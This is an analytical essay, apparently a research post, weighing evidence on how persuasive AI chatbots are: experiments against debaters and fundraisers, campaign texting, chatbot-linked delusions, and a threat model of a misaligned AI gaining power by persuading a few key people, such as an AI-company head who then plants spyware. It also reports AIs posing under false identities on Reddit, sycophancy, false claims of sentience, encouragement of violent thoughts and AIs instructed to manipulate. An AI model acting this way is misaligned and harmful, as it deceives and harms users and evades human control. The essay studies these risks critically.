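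Both views fit the data, but they lead to different forecasts. An advantage from volume is limited by how much people can read. Under the logarithmic relationship, each doubling of the number of claims adds about 2.6 points. If an AI doubled its claims to 74 by writing twice as much, the volunteer would have to read some 3,800 words in about 14 minutes while also typing replies, and most people would start skimming. We know of no such limit on insight. If later models beat coached debaters even at 51 words per message, that would be much better evidence for the kind of persuasion that worries people who believe in control.

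### Pence for Save the Children

The fourth experiment tested whether the AI could also persuade people to give money. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with the fundraising firm AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The cause therefore suited the firm's 18 canvassers about as well as any could. The canvassers again earned £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes.

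Each volunteer chatted with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, except those in the control group, who chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After the chat, volunteers received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity.

The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.4p compared with the control group (interval 0.0 to 12.8). The AI raised it by 17.2p (11.3 to 23.1), 10.8p more than the canvassers (6.4 to 15.1). The AI got six more people in every hundred to donate than the canvassers did, and its donors gave 12.9p more on average. The AI's effect was about 2.7 times as large as the canvassers', but that ratio is much less certain than the difference in pence because the canvassers' effect may have been close to zero.

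This is good evidence that the AI's advantage isn't confined to questionnaires. But Linch thinks the paper substantially overstates the result, since giving up fractions of a pound may not be a good guide to real donations. AppcoUK's donors to Save the Children gave an average of about £36.50, while the volunteers only had to give up part of a bonus they had just received. The experiment also didn't include a slowed-down AI, so we can't tell whether volume explains the AI's lead here as well.

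Volunteers rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all 14 statements about how their partner had encouraged them to give. The largest difference was for helping them plan when and how to donate, which the researchers hadn't told the AI to do. The AI may have picked up several fundraising techniques unprompted. But people who enjoy a conversation tend to rate everything about it favourably, which could also explain the higher scores.

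### Ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited all the volunteers to answer the same questions again, a median of ten months after the conversation for the first two experiments. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, about 5% of its original size. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

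Volunteers from the donation experiment received another £1 and faced the same choice again a median of four and a half months after their conversation. The AI no longer had any detectable effect on what they gave. The follow-up wasn't preregistered, and people who return after many months may differ from those who don't, so its exact percentages are less reliable than the immediate results.

Most of the fading probably happens early. If the AI's effect had shrunk by the same proportion every month to reach 15% after ten months, 83% would have remained after the first. But in the earlier British experiments, only about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The remaining 1.9 points may therefore last quite a while, although the two studies used different models and issues.

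How much the fading matters depends on the persuader's goal. A campaign that talks to voters ten months before an election would gain very little from a single conversation, but a fraudster only needs the target to stay persuaded until the payment goes through.

### How far the AI is ahead of individual humans

Even if the AI is more persuasive than the average human persuader, a few people could match or beat it. To check, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments. The best, a coached debater, had an effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI's 13.9 in the same analysis.

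These estimates are less informative about exceptional people than they seem. A debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, so luck could easily make an ordinary one look brilliant. The statistical model therefore pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average, and the best estimate was barely above the coached debaters' average of 9.7. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates (the coached debaters count twice) were significantly above the AI's at the usual 5% threshold. If everyone had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would have been by chance. The data therefore give no sign of a human who beats the AI, though such a person could have gone undetected.

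The adjusted estimates imply that expert persuaders differ very little from one another. If we take the standard deviation between persuaders to be about 0.7 points, the AI's lead over the elite debaters in this analysis is

(13.9 − 8.3) / 0.7 = 8 standard deviations

On an IQ scale, a score 8 standard deviations above the mean would be 220. On the scale that the volunteers used, the same lead is 5.6 points out of 100. This modest lead equals so many standard deviations because the human persuaders' scores are so close together.

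The figure of 8 is also sensitive to the numbers behind it. The standard deviation of 0.7 is a substituted estimate, not taken directly from the debaters' own results, and a slightly larger value would shrink the lead a great deal. For the tournament winners, the researchers put the chance that a new member of the group would beat the AI at 0.09%. If the winners' abilities follow a bell curve, that implies a standard deviation of about 2 points and a lead of only about three standard deviations. Using the 4.6-point lead from the first experiment alone would put the AI 6.6 standard deviations ahead of the debaters instead of 8.

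A safer comparison sets the AI's lead against the range of human results. Coached champions had an effect of 9.7 points, 5.0 more than the 4.7 for random laypeople. The AI's effect was 4.1 points larger than the champions', so its lead over them was almost as large as the gap between champions and laypeople.

This counts against the view that humans are close to the ceiling in persuasion, at least when both sides type at their own speed. As with poker, a narrow spread among human experts didn't mean that there was little room above them. But sceptics can still argue that there is a low ceiling on how persuasive anyone can be with a given number of words, and that the AI just uses more words. The tie at human speed is what we would expect if they were right, but also what we would expect if current models happen to be about as good as trained debaters with short messages and later models will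 improve.

An AI that leads human debaters by many standard deviations may still move a particular person less than a debater would. If the noise in a single conversation has a standard deviation of 15 points, the earlier formula for Ann and Ben gives an AI with a 5.6-point lead only about a 60% chance of moving a volunteer further than a debater would.

### People and settings the experiments left out

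The study included no politicians, salespeople or negotiators. They might do better than competitive debaters, who mostly learn to impress judges, whereas a salesperson has to get the customer to agree. The study also didn't include friends or relatives, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that an AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust.

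All the conversations used text, so we can't tell how the AI would compare by voice or face to face. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people talk several times faster. A speaking AI would also have to slow down enough for its listener to follow, so it would lose much of its advantage in speed. Rapport and standing may matter more in person. However, the researchers cite evidence that political messages are only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and that adding attentive listening to video conversations doesn't make them more persuasive. So we shouldn't assume that humans would win by voice or face to face.

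The chat platform may have held the human persuaders back. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers stopped them from pasting text or starting to type while they waited for a reply. Outside a study, a campaigner could paste in prepared paragraphs full of facts, which could reduce AI's advantage. The volunteers had also agreed to give the conversation their attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI beat the experts but calls this "easy-mode persuasion", since people in ordinary life can ignore the message.

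## From paid experiments to the world outside

Researchers pay volunteers to read what a chatbot writes, but nobody pays voters to do so. To estimate what the same chatbot would do to a whole population, we have to multiply the laboratory effect by several fractions:

average shift = reached × engaged × effect × remaining

Here "reached" is the share of the population who get the first message, and "engaged" is the share of those who then have a conversation. The effect is the average shift among people who have a conversation, and "remaining" is the share of that shift left on the day it matters. Opposing messages then reduce the result. In a paid experiment, "reached" and "engaged" are close to 1, and so is "remaining" if the researchers ask for the final rating straight after the chat.

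### Attention and access

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is even harder. His evidence that AI can persuade comes from the experiments described earlier, and his doubts are about what happens before and after the conversation.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* gives some figures on attention from the 2026 US midterm elections. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used AI agents to text voters. Of the 23,000 texts it sent, about 400 (1.7%) led to a back-and-forth conversation. The pro-Harris AI in the American election experiment gained about three votes in every hundred conversations. At that rate, Parsi would have gained about 12 votes.

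Vector Political, a Democratic firm that trains such agents, reported over 35,000 conversations from more than 3 million texts, a rate of about 1.2%. The firm says that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay for at least an hour. Tadepalli attributes that range to the same campaign as the 1.7%, but the firm was describing its agents in general. If the range applies to all 35,000 conversations, between 3,500 and 7,000 of them lasted at least an hour, or one or two for every thousand texts.

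A more persuasive model wouldn't necessarily get more voters to reply to campaign texts. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), the Republican strategist Eric Wilson says a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when the voter answers.

Texting also removes much of the advantage an AI gets from being able to write more than a person. The head of Convos, another firm in this business, told NPR that the long political text is finished, and that his company guides its bots to write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. In the experiments with debaters, an AI limited to about 51 words per message only tied with its coached opponents. The models behind these bots might therefore do better with a voter who wanted long answers. Convos also restricts its agents to material the campaign has supplied, which should reduce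 false claims but leaves them fewer facts to use. Vector trains its agents in deep canvassing, although in the British experiments this worked less well than telling the model to be persuasive.

### Trust, and a trial that hid the machine

Tadepalli argues that volunteers treat an AI as a trusted source by default, while voters have reasons for suspicion. A woman in Cleveland who gets up to five political texts a day told NPR she has no idea who is sending them. Some states, including California, require campaigns to disclose in the first message that a bot is writing. Josh Justice, who runs a conventional texting company, thinks a disclaimer makes texting by bot more ethical but defeats its purpose.

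He may be too pessimistic about disclosure. The election experiments in three countries changed people's preferences even though participants knew they were talking to an AI. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, describes a woman who told an agent about coming to terms with her parents' racism, even though it had introduced itself as a digital assistant. She said she had never shared this with anyone. Santalucia sells the product, but his story suggests that some people will confide in a machine once they have started talking to it, and that disclosure may matter more to whether they start.

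Researchers from the University of Zurich avoided the problem by not telling people. Their AI posted under anonymous accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The original poster can publicly credit a reply that succeeds, and these credits form a rough record of who persuades whom.

According to Linch, the AI's accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds. In different posts, the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. When the trial became public in 2025, Reddit threatened legal action and the researchers' preliminary abstract disappeared from the internet. The university said the findings would not be published, so the percentile comes from work that was never peer reviewed.

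A high percentile on a forum can also be misleading. Suppose every human comment has a 3% chance of changing the poster's mind, and each user writes five comments. About 86% (0.97⁵) of users will then have no successes. An AI with the same 3% chance that posts a thousand comments would have a success rate close to 3% and would rank above those 86%. Researchers can correct for this, for example by comparing the AI only with people who post often, but it is hard to judge how well they did so without a published paper.

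Linch contrasts the result with an OpenAI test in which contractors rated written arguments of the kind found on the same forum. GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile. On a bell curve, that is 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, well below the 98th percentile, which is 2.1 above it. Linch takes this gap as a sign that laboratory tests understate what AI can do. But the contractors judged the quality of arguments, while Reddit users reported whether they had changed their minds, and invented life stories may have helped persuade them.

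The audience was unusually favourable, because everyone who posts on r/changemyview has asked for counter-arguments. Linch still finds the trial more realistic than most studies in one respect, since it involved lying, and people who use AI for illegitimate ends will lie too. He is right that ethical rules keep this kind of persuasion out of most experiments. The trial is some evidence that a hidden AI can do well with people who are already looking for counter-arguments, but it doesn't show how it would do with others.

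### Rival messages and fading

In most persuasion experiments, volunteers hear one side. According to the news service of Washington University in St. Louis (WashU, 2026), Betsy Sinclair and colleagues tested what happens when a competing message comes first. Before the 2024 American election, they showed some voters a short AI-written article that warned them about a false rumour, such as one about voting machines, and explained why it was wrong. Other voters read about remote work and city planning. The researchers then gave people an article promoting the rumour, adapted from real ones on Breitbart.

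Among voters who had no warning, the article raised confidence in the rumour by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale. Among those who had read the warning, confidence fell slightly. The difference between the groups was 0.55 points at first and smaller a week later. With 4,293 registered voters in the experiment, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the warning came just before the rumour, which is the best possible timing. A propagandist could also use the same method to prepare people against a true story.

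The best-known argument for expecting little from political campaigns comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018). They combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans choose. Some early contact did change minds, but the effect had faded by election day.

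Those experiments tested the usual leaflets, phone calls and doorstep visits, so they don't measure the effect of a much better persuader. They do show that little of an effect may remain after months of news, party loyalty and messages from the other side. An AI would face the same competition, and the other side could use AI too.

### The effect on a whole electorate

In the experiments with expert persuaders, 1.9 percentage points of the AI's effect remained ten months after the conversations. If 5% of voters had such a conversation, the average across the electorate would move by 0.05 × 1.9, or about 0.1 points. The 5% is an assumption, and a generous one for a campaign that relies on texts.

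| Share of voters who hold a conversation | Effect on them | Average shift across all voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, the rate for Parsi's texts | 1.9 pp | 0.03 pp |
| 5% | 1.9 pp | 0.10 pp |
| 5%, while a rival AI reaches another 3% | 1.9 pp | 0.04 pp |
| 5%, just before the vote | 12.9 pp | 0.65 pp |
| 50% | 1.9 pp | 0.95 pp |

If both sides reached 5% with equally persuasive systems, the shifts would cancel out. The fourth row uses the effect measured right after the conversation, which is nearly seven times as large as the effect remaining after ten months.

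These are points of agreement with a policy, and fewer people may change their vote. The calculation also assumes that people who answer a campaign respond like paid volunteers. If most of them already support the candidate, the AI will change fewer opinions, although it may get more of them to vote.

Comparisons with advertising also have to account for reach. David Rand, who worked on the three-country study, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that the effects in the American experiment were perhaps three to four times those of a standard political ad. That is the effect per person, so an ad that reached ten times as many people would still have a larger total effect on the electorate.

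The cost of reaching people also limits how much money AI can save. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching them, compared with $100 for traditional methods. With $10 million, a campaign would persuade 133,000 to 208,000 people instead of 100,000. This is a useful gain, but far smaller than one might expect from software that can talk to thousands of people at once.

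The $100 estimate for traditional methods is hard to reconcile with Kalla and Broockman's finding that traditional contact has almost no effect in general elections, which implies a far higher cost per persuaded voter. The costs of AI and traditional methods also depend on how long the effect lasts. If the estimates count people persuaded on the day of the conversation, and only 40% of the effect remains when they vote, the AI's cost rises to between $120 and $188, and the cost of traditional methods rises too.

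### What the missing evidence can prove

Tadepalli mainly argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, we should see it working. He looks at elections and social media, finds nearly no sign of it, and concludes that success in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world.

His most expensive example is advertising. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports an estimate that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the midterms. One ad showed prominent Democrats plotting inside a Trojan horse with a banner that read "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM". More than 90% of the spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost.

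Strategists judged that such ads had not made a memorable difference, but nobody had tested this by comparing similar voters who did and didn't see them. The ads are also a poor test of the experimental results, because researchers found the advantage in conversation, and people viewing AI-generated pictures could not ask questions or raise objections.

Tadepalli considers the polls his most compelling evidence. He argues that if AI messages had won votes late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, because they bought most of the AI ads. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But a four-point error could easily hide a shift of one point, let alone 0.1. To measure a shift of 0.1 points to within 0.1 either way, an experiment would need about 480,000 people in each of two groups, if ratings have a standard deviation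 of 25. Democrats also used AI, including Vector's texting agents, so the direction of the polling error is weak evidence about whether AI messages won votes.

Foreign propaganda is a better test of motivation, because the people behind it have few scruples. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models, which described five. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far operations had spread, and many faked engagement by having ChatGPT reply to their own posts. This is good evidence that access to a language model doesn't bring an audience. But OpenAI could report only the operations it had caught, and an operation that gets little attention may be easier to write about than one that blends in.

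He also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, and doubts that any of them changed anyone's mind. He may be right, but people often don't remember where they picked up an opinion. Fake accounts can also make a view look more common than it is, even if no single post persuades anyone.

The absence of visible effects rules out some possibilities. If AI had moved the American electorate ten points towards one party in 2026, the results would hardly have looked so ordinary. But an effect of a few tenths of a point could have gone unnoticed, as could a larger effect in a few places. Tadepalli's evidence is also limited to politics and social media, so it doesn't cover fraud or sales. A fraudster with an effective method would have no reason to publish its success rate.

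Campaigns can also have reasons not to publish results. Santalucia told NPR that his clients don't want to share their "secret sauce", and that it is unclear how the public will react to the technology. But the companies that sell these tools have a strong reason to advertise a large effect on votes, and a campaign could measure the effect by choosing at random which voters get the texts and surveying both groups afterwards. When the companies talk to reporters, they cite the number of conversations and how long people stay in them. The lack of published results is mild evidence that the effects are not spectacular.

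Linch is less categorical than Tadepalli. He ranks current AI between the median human and the median professional at persuasion, judging professionals such as salespeople and diplomats in their own fields. He accepts that the experiments suggest a higher ranking, but gives more weight to his overall impression that AI persuasion has achieved little in the world. He describes his uncertainty as moderate.

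Linch counts getting attention as part of persuasion, so it is fair to mark AI down when voters ignore its texts. But AI can also have little impact because it is little used. A consultant quoted by CBS News says campaigns are still in the experimental stage with AI texting. Linch's ranking is an estimate of what today's systems achieve across many tasks, most of which no one has tested, so it doesn't contradict the finding that AI beats experts in typed conversations.

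### When people come to the chatbot

The low figures in the calculation come mostly from the assumption that few people will have the conversation. That is reasonable for a campaign that texts strangers, but hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots by choice, so whoever controls a popular model doesn't need to get their attention.

About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). One user, Adam Johnson of West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, bringing up his own values and asking about the issues he cared about. Parsi's agents got that kind of attention from fewer than one in fifty of the people they texted. ChatGPT told Johnson it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote.

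The last row of the table roughly shows what could happen if a company dropped that restraint. If half of all voters each had one persuasive conversation, the average shift after ten months would be about one point. Repeated conversations could have a larger effect. The earlier estimate for monthly conversations levelled off at about 16 points, which would average 8 points across the electorate if half of all voters took part. That figure goes well beyond the evidence, because it assumes that users would keep listening to a chatbot that argued for the same side every month. Many would notice and switch to a competitor. A subtler bias would be safer for the company, but it would probably also persuade people less.

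Outsiders might have trouble detecting a subtle bias. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI shapes people's experience of the world, told NPR that AI companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources, so it is hard to know what biases affect the answers. He also expects chatbots to reinforce people's existing leanings. That would make people more confident without changing their minds, and if supporters of both parties moved further apart, the shift might not show up in average opinion.

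Some organisations have started to check what chatbots tell voters. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes an ongoing study of seven widely used chatbots. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Some chatbots listed candidates to vote for. Anthropic objected that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers used a programming interface, but the researchers say they found comparable results through the website. The study measures what chatbots write, so it can't show how many people believed the answers or changed their vote.

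A campaign can also influence these conversations without owning the model. Marketplace describes a candidate for a transit board in the Denver area who found that chatbots didn't recognise the office he was running for. He created profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election website, so that the site would list the race. This helped voters, but someone could use the same method to plant misleading material for chatbots to find.

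*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a more extreme case, in which an AI can reach a person, their close allies and nearly everything they see on social media. People might be unable to avoid it. No AI has that reach today, and competition between companies makes it harder to get. Multiplying by 5% would make little sense in this case, and people could no longer rely on friends as an independent check. Fading would also offer less protection, because an AI that talks to someone every day can repeat its case before the effect of the last conversation wears off.

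## Whether persuading a few people would be enough

The sufficiency claim is that an AI that wanted power might need to persuade only a handful of the right people, not the thousands of voters a campaign has to persuade to swing an election. *Slightly super persuasion will do* describes two ways this could come true. An AI could back many ambitious people at once and put more effort into those who made progress, until one of them ran a country. Or it could win over the head of an AI company. It could then hide spyware in code written with the company's models, which runs almost everywhere, and look for more allies among the company's hundreds of millions of users.

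According to the essay, a superintelligence would probably find quicker routes to power than backing politicians, but history proves that backing them can work. Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte took over whole countries with only human abilities, so an AI that chose and advised people like them could presumably do the same.

### A market for power

The essay responds to a friend of its author who thinks there is something close to an efficient market for power. In an efficient financial market, other traders have already taken any easy profit. In politics, rivals are likewise already using the easy ways to gain power, and they resist anyone who finds a new one. The friend adds that people adapt to new tricks and even to unexplained events, whereas an attacker can suddenly take control of a computer that was working normally.

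The historical examples give both sides some support. Other countries formed alliances against Napoleon and Hitler and defeated them, but only after years of war, and the state that Lenin founded lasted about 70 years. People adapted too late to prevent these takeovers, and an AI might need only a few years. The essay points out that twentieth-century dictators could make their subjects build whatever the military needed, including Stalin's atomic bomb. An AI with that much power could order people to build machines that would let it do without human help, provided it knew how to design them.

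The objection that Lenin and Hitler were lucky is harder to dismiss, since Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity. The essay replies that an AI could also wait for an opportunity, or could destabilise a society itself. It also argues that dictators' success can't have been pure luck, because very few people want power as openly as Lenin and Hitler did, but the trait is much more common among dictators.

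A trait can be common among winners and still be little help in picking one. Suppose 50,000 people in a country dream of ruling it and one of them will succeed. If an AI backs 100 of them at random and doesn't improve their chances, there is a 0.2% chance that it has backed the winner. If its help makes each of them 100 times as likely to succeed, the chance rises to 20%. Backing many people therefore works only if the AI's help makes an enormous difference or the AI is very good at spotting talent, and the historical cases can't show whether either is true.

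An AI that helped someone gain power would not necessarily control them afterwards. The conservative politicians who helped make Hitler chancellor in 1933 wrongly thought they could control him. An AI would have to keep its influence over a ruler who no longer needed its help as much and who could order somebody to switch it off.

One reader of the essay suggests that if AI makes everyone more persuasive, more people will compete for power and power will spread out. Another replies that a few owners of very expensive machinery could end up with nearly all of it. The friend's market argument is strongest when many people have AIs of similar ability, and it weakens as one AI gets further ahead of the rest.

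### One success in a thousand attempts

Much of the appeal of the sufficiency claim comes from the number of people an AI could approach. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading any given person to do something seriously harmful, and the attempts are independent. After 10,000 attempts it should have about 10 successes. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

But the chance for a single named person is still 1 in 1,000, however many other people the AI talks to.

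| What the AI needs | Chance of getting it |
|---|---|
| One named person | 0.1% |
| Any one of 10 named people | 1% |
| Any one of 200 employees with the right access | 18% |
| Any one of 10,000 people | 99.995% |
| Both of two named people | 0.0001% |

The two routes in the essay therefore differ greatly, because an AI looking for ambitious politicians can choose from thousands of people, while only a few people run leading AI companies. The last row shows why banks and armies often require two people to approve a dangerous act. If the chance of persuading each person is one in a thousand and they decide independently, the chance of persuading both is one in a million.

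In practice, attempts are not independent, because people talk to each other. Suppose the AI approaches one person at a time, and each failed attempt has a chance r of leading to a report that ends the whole campaign. If p is the chance of success per attempt, the chance that the AI succeeds before somebody stops it is

p / (p + r(1 − p))

People can protect each other quite well even if they rarely report failed attempts to persuade them. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the chance of a success before the first report is 50% when one failure in 1,000 is reported, 9% when one in 100 is, and only 1% when one in 10 is.

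An AI could get round this by approaching all 10,000 people at once. If one failure in 100 leads to a report, it would have about 10 allies and 100 reports at roughly the same time. The outcome would then depend on whether the allies could act decisively before their employers or the authorities reacted. Ten people who can each launch a cyberattack in an afternoon are more dangerous than ten who need years to build a political party.

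The attempts may also all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI's method works on one person in 100 and a 90% chance that it works on nobody. Each target still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving in, and the average number of successes in 10,000 attempts is still 10. But the chance of at least one success is now only 10%, because more attempts don't help if the method works on nobody. We know far too little about persuading people to commit harmful acts to say which case is closer to the truth.

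### Delusions after long use

The cases of "AI psychosis" that the essay relies on usually involve delusions, beliefs that people hold despite strong evidence against them. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026), Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analysed 185 reports that a support group collected from people who said a chatbot had harmed them, or from their relatives, partners and friends. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports (55%) described delusions. In about half of those, the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs.

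The reported consequences included social isolation in more than half of the reports, the breakdown of a relationship in a third, and the loss of a job in 17%. Four relatives or friends described a suicide. The people had typically used a chatbot for about a year, far longer than any persuasion experiment.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the chatbot logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. They had a language model label the messages after checking a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in about a third of cases.

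One of these users began writing as a prophet and tried to found a church. Another asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards, then pasted the message into a series of new conversations. The second case is the best support in the logs for the essay's claim that some people act in the interests of an AI "persona". But the user asked for the message and wanted the persona to survive, so we don't need to assume that the chatbot was pursuing a plan of its own.

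### Influence, illness and self-selection

At least three explanations fit such cases. The chatbot may have caused the delusion, it may have worsened an illness that was already developing, or it may have made little difference to a person who was becoming ill and brought the delusion to it. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) notes that the evidence hadn't yet shown whether users and chatbots strengthen each other's false beliefs in a feedback loop or whether users would have followed much the same path anyway. Even if a chatbot endorsed a delusion, that doesn't prove it made the delusion worse, because contradicting a delusion often doesn't help.

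Of the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied, 32% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis and 6% a psychotic disorder. The first figure is probably too low, because the questionnaire for people reporting on someone else lists no question about earlier diagnoses. Only 9% of those reports mentioned one, compared with 55% of reports by people describing their own experience. The raters suspected a new mental illness in 45% of reports, but they often disagreed about which ones. Morrin and colleagues say that their sample can't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it, because people chose to report it and nobody verified the accounts.

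Coincidence alone would produce many such stories. If one person in 10,000 developed psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to AI, 80,000 users of a chatbot with 800 million users would develop it each year. Some of them would discuss their delusions with the chatbot at length.

OpenAI's own figures have the same problem. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with over 800 million weekly users, these percentages represent 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

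OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even an accurate system may flag many people who don't have it. Suppose that 5 users in every 10,000 really show signs of psychosis or mania. If the system catches four of them and wrongly flags three of the other 9,995, it will report a rate of 0.07%, and 240,000 of the 560,000 people will have been flagged by mistake. The figures also include people whose symptoms have nothing to do with ChatGPT. They are useful for planning help for users in distress, but they don't measure how many people a chatbot has influenced.

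### Attachment and what it gives an AI

People can become attached to a chatbot while knowing what it is. One man interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) had a romantic relationship with a persona he had built. He told it that he knew it wasn't real but wished he could hold it. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about confiding in an AI because there seemed to be no one else to talk to. Loneliness may therefore lead people to chatbots as well as result from using them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites only a correlation between heavy use and signs of emotional dependence.

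People who are attached to a chatbot won't necessarily obey it. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one AI companion over more than a year. When an update made the companion colder, the user grieved and then stopped using it. Users of Replika, a companion app, have also reported intense loss after the company changed the product, according to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026). These people cared a great deal about their chatbots, but part of what they cared about was being treated the way they liked, so an AI that started making unwelcome demands might lose them.

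Some users became strongly attached to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. A reader of *Slightly super persuasion will do* imagines a similarly likeable AI that gets several talented people attached to it and encourages them to work together on its behalf. The same reader doubts that current models could recruit the young engineers and security experts most useful to it. Most of the people this reader had seen profess love for GPT-4o or Claude were older, and about four fifths were women. This is one person's impression, but it raises a problem for the claim that persuading a few people would be enough, because the people most open to an AI may not be those who can give it power. Someone who has become isolated and lost a job is also less useful as an ally than before.

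Developers partly determine how much their models encourage attachment. OpenAI reports that, in difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, clinicians judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o.

### Trials that lasted weeks

Randomised trials avoid self-selection. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies. In the longest, 1,364 Americans were randomly assigned to one of four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal matters with an AI every other day. The first group's AI agreed with them, the second's stayed neutral and the third's challenged them. The fourth group had no AI.

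People usually preferred to take personal advice from friends and family, but the agreeable AI narrowed this preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral one. Its users were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70. Both differences were small, and people didn't spend less time with others. The agreeable AI also didn't make people significantly more certain of their views than the neutral one did. This is slight evidence against the idea that a few weeks of flattery will push ordinary people towards delusion, although this AI had no memory of earlier conversations.

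*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the AI warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who talked to the warm versions were, on average over the month, 6 points more upset when the conversations ended, and they were more interested in having an AI companion in future.

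The researchers looked for people who missed the AI more and liked it less over time, a pattern they compare to dependence. It appeared in 23% of participants, and was about 4 percentage points more common among those given a warm AI than among those given a cold one. Most people with the pattern would therefore probably have shown it with a cold AI too. The pattern is a pair of trends in questionnaire answers, not a diagnosis, and the warm AI had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

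Moderate warmth had the greatest effect, and the warmest version put people off, so an AI can't make people ever more attached just by becoming more affectionate. Individual differences also matter. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes another four-week trial, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which people who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more dependent on it.

One of Kirk and colleagues' results may help explain the delusions. After four weeks, people who had talked to a warm AI agreed about 5 points more strongly that AI systems are really conscious, even though nobody had tried to persuade them of this. A single conversation had no such effect. Belief in AI consciousness was also the most common theme among the delusions reported to the support group, appearing in 46% of the reports. A 5-point shift is far from a delusion, but it shows that repeated conversations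 can move a belief in that direction in people who didn't choose their chatbot.

These trials can't rule out rare, severe reactions. If one person in 1,000 became seriously deluded, a trial of 2,000 people would contain about two such cases, too few to distinguish from chance. Researchers would need to follow hundreds of thousands of users to detect effects that rare.

### Deliberate manipulation

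Akbulut and colleagues told the AI to steer people towards a particular view or choice, which nobody had done in the weeks-long trials. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who had to form a view on a policy, divide imaginary savings between a safe fund and a risky one, or choose between two food supplements. One version of the AI had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, but was told not to deceive. Another had the same kind of goal and was told to use manipulative tactics such as false urgency and appeals to guilt. The comparison group read cards that favoured one side.

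| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on the policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched their main choice of fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave up part of a bonus to support their side on the policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested part of a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
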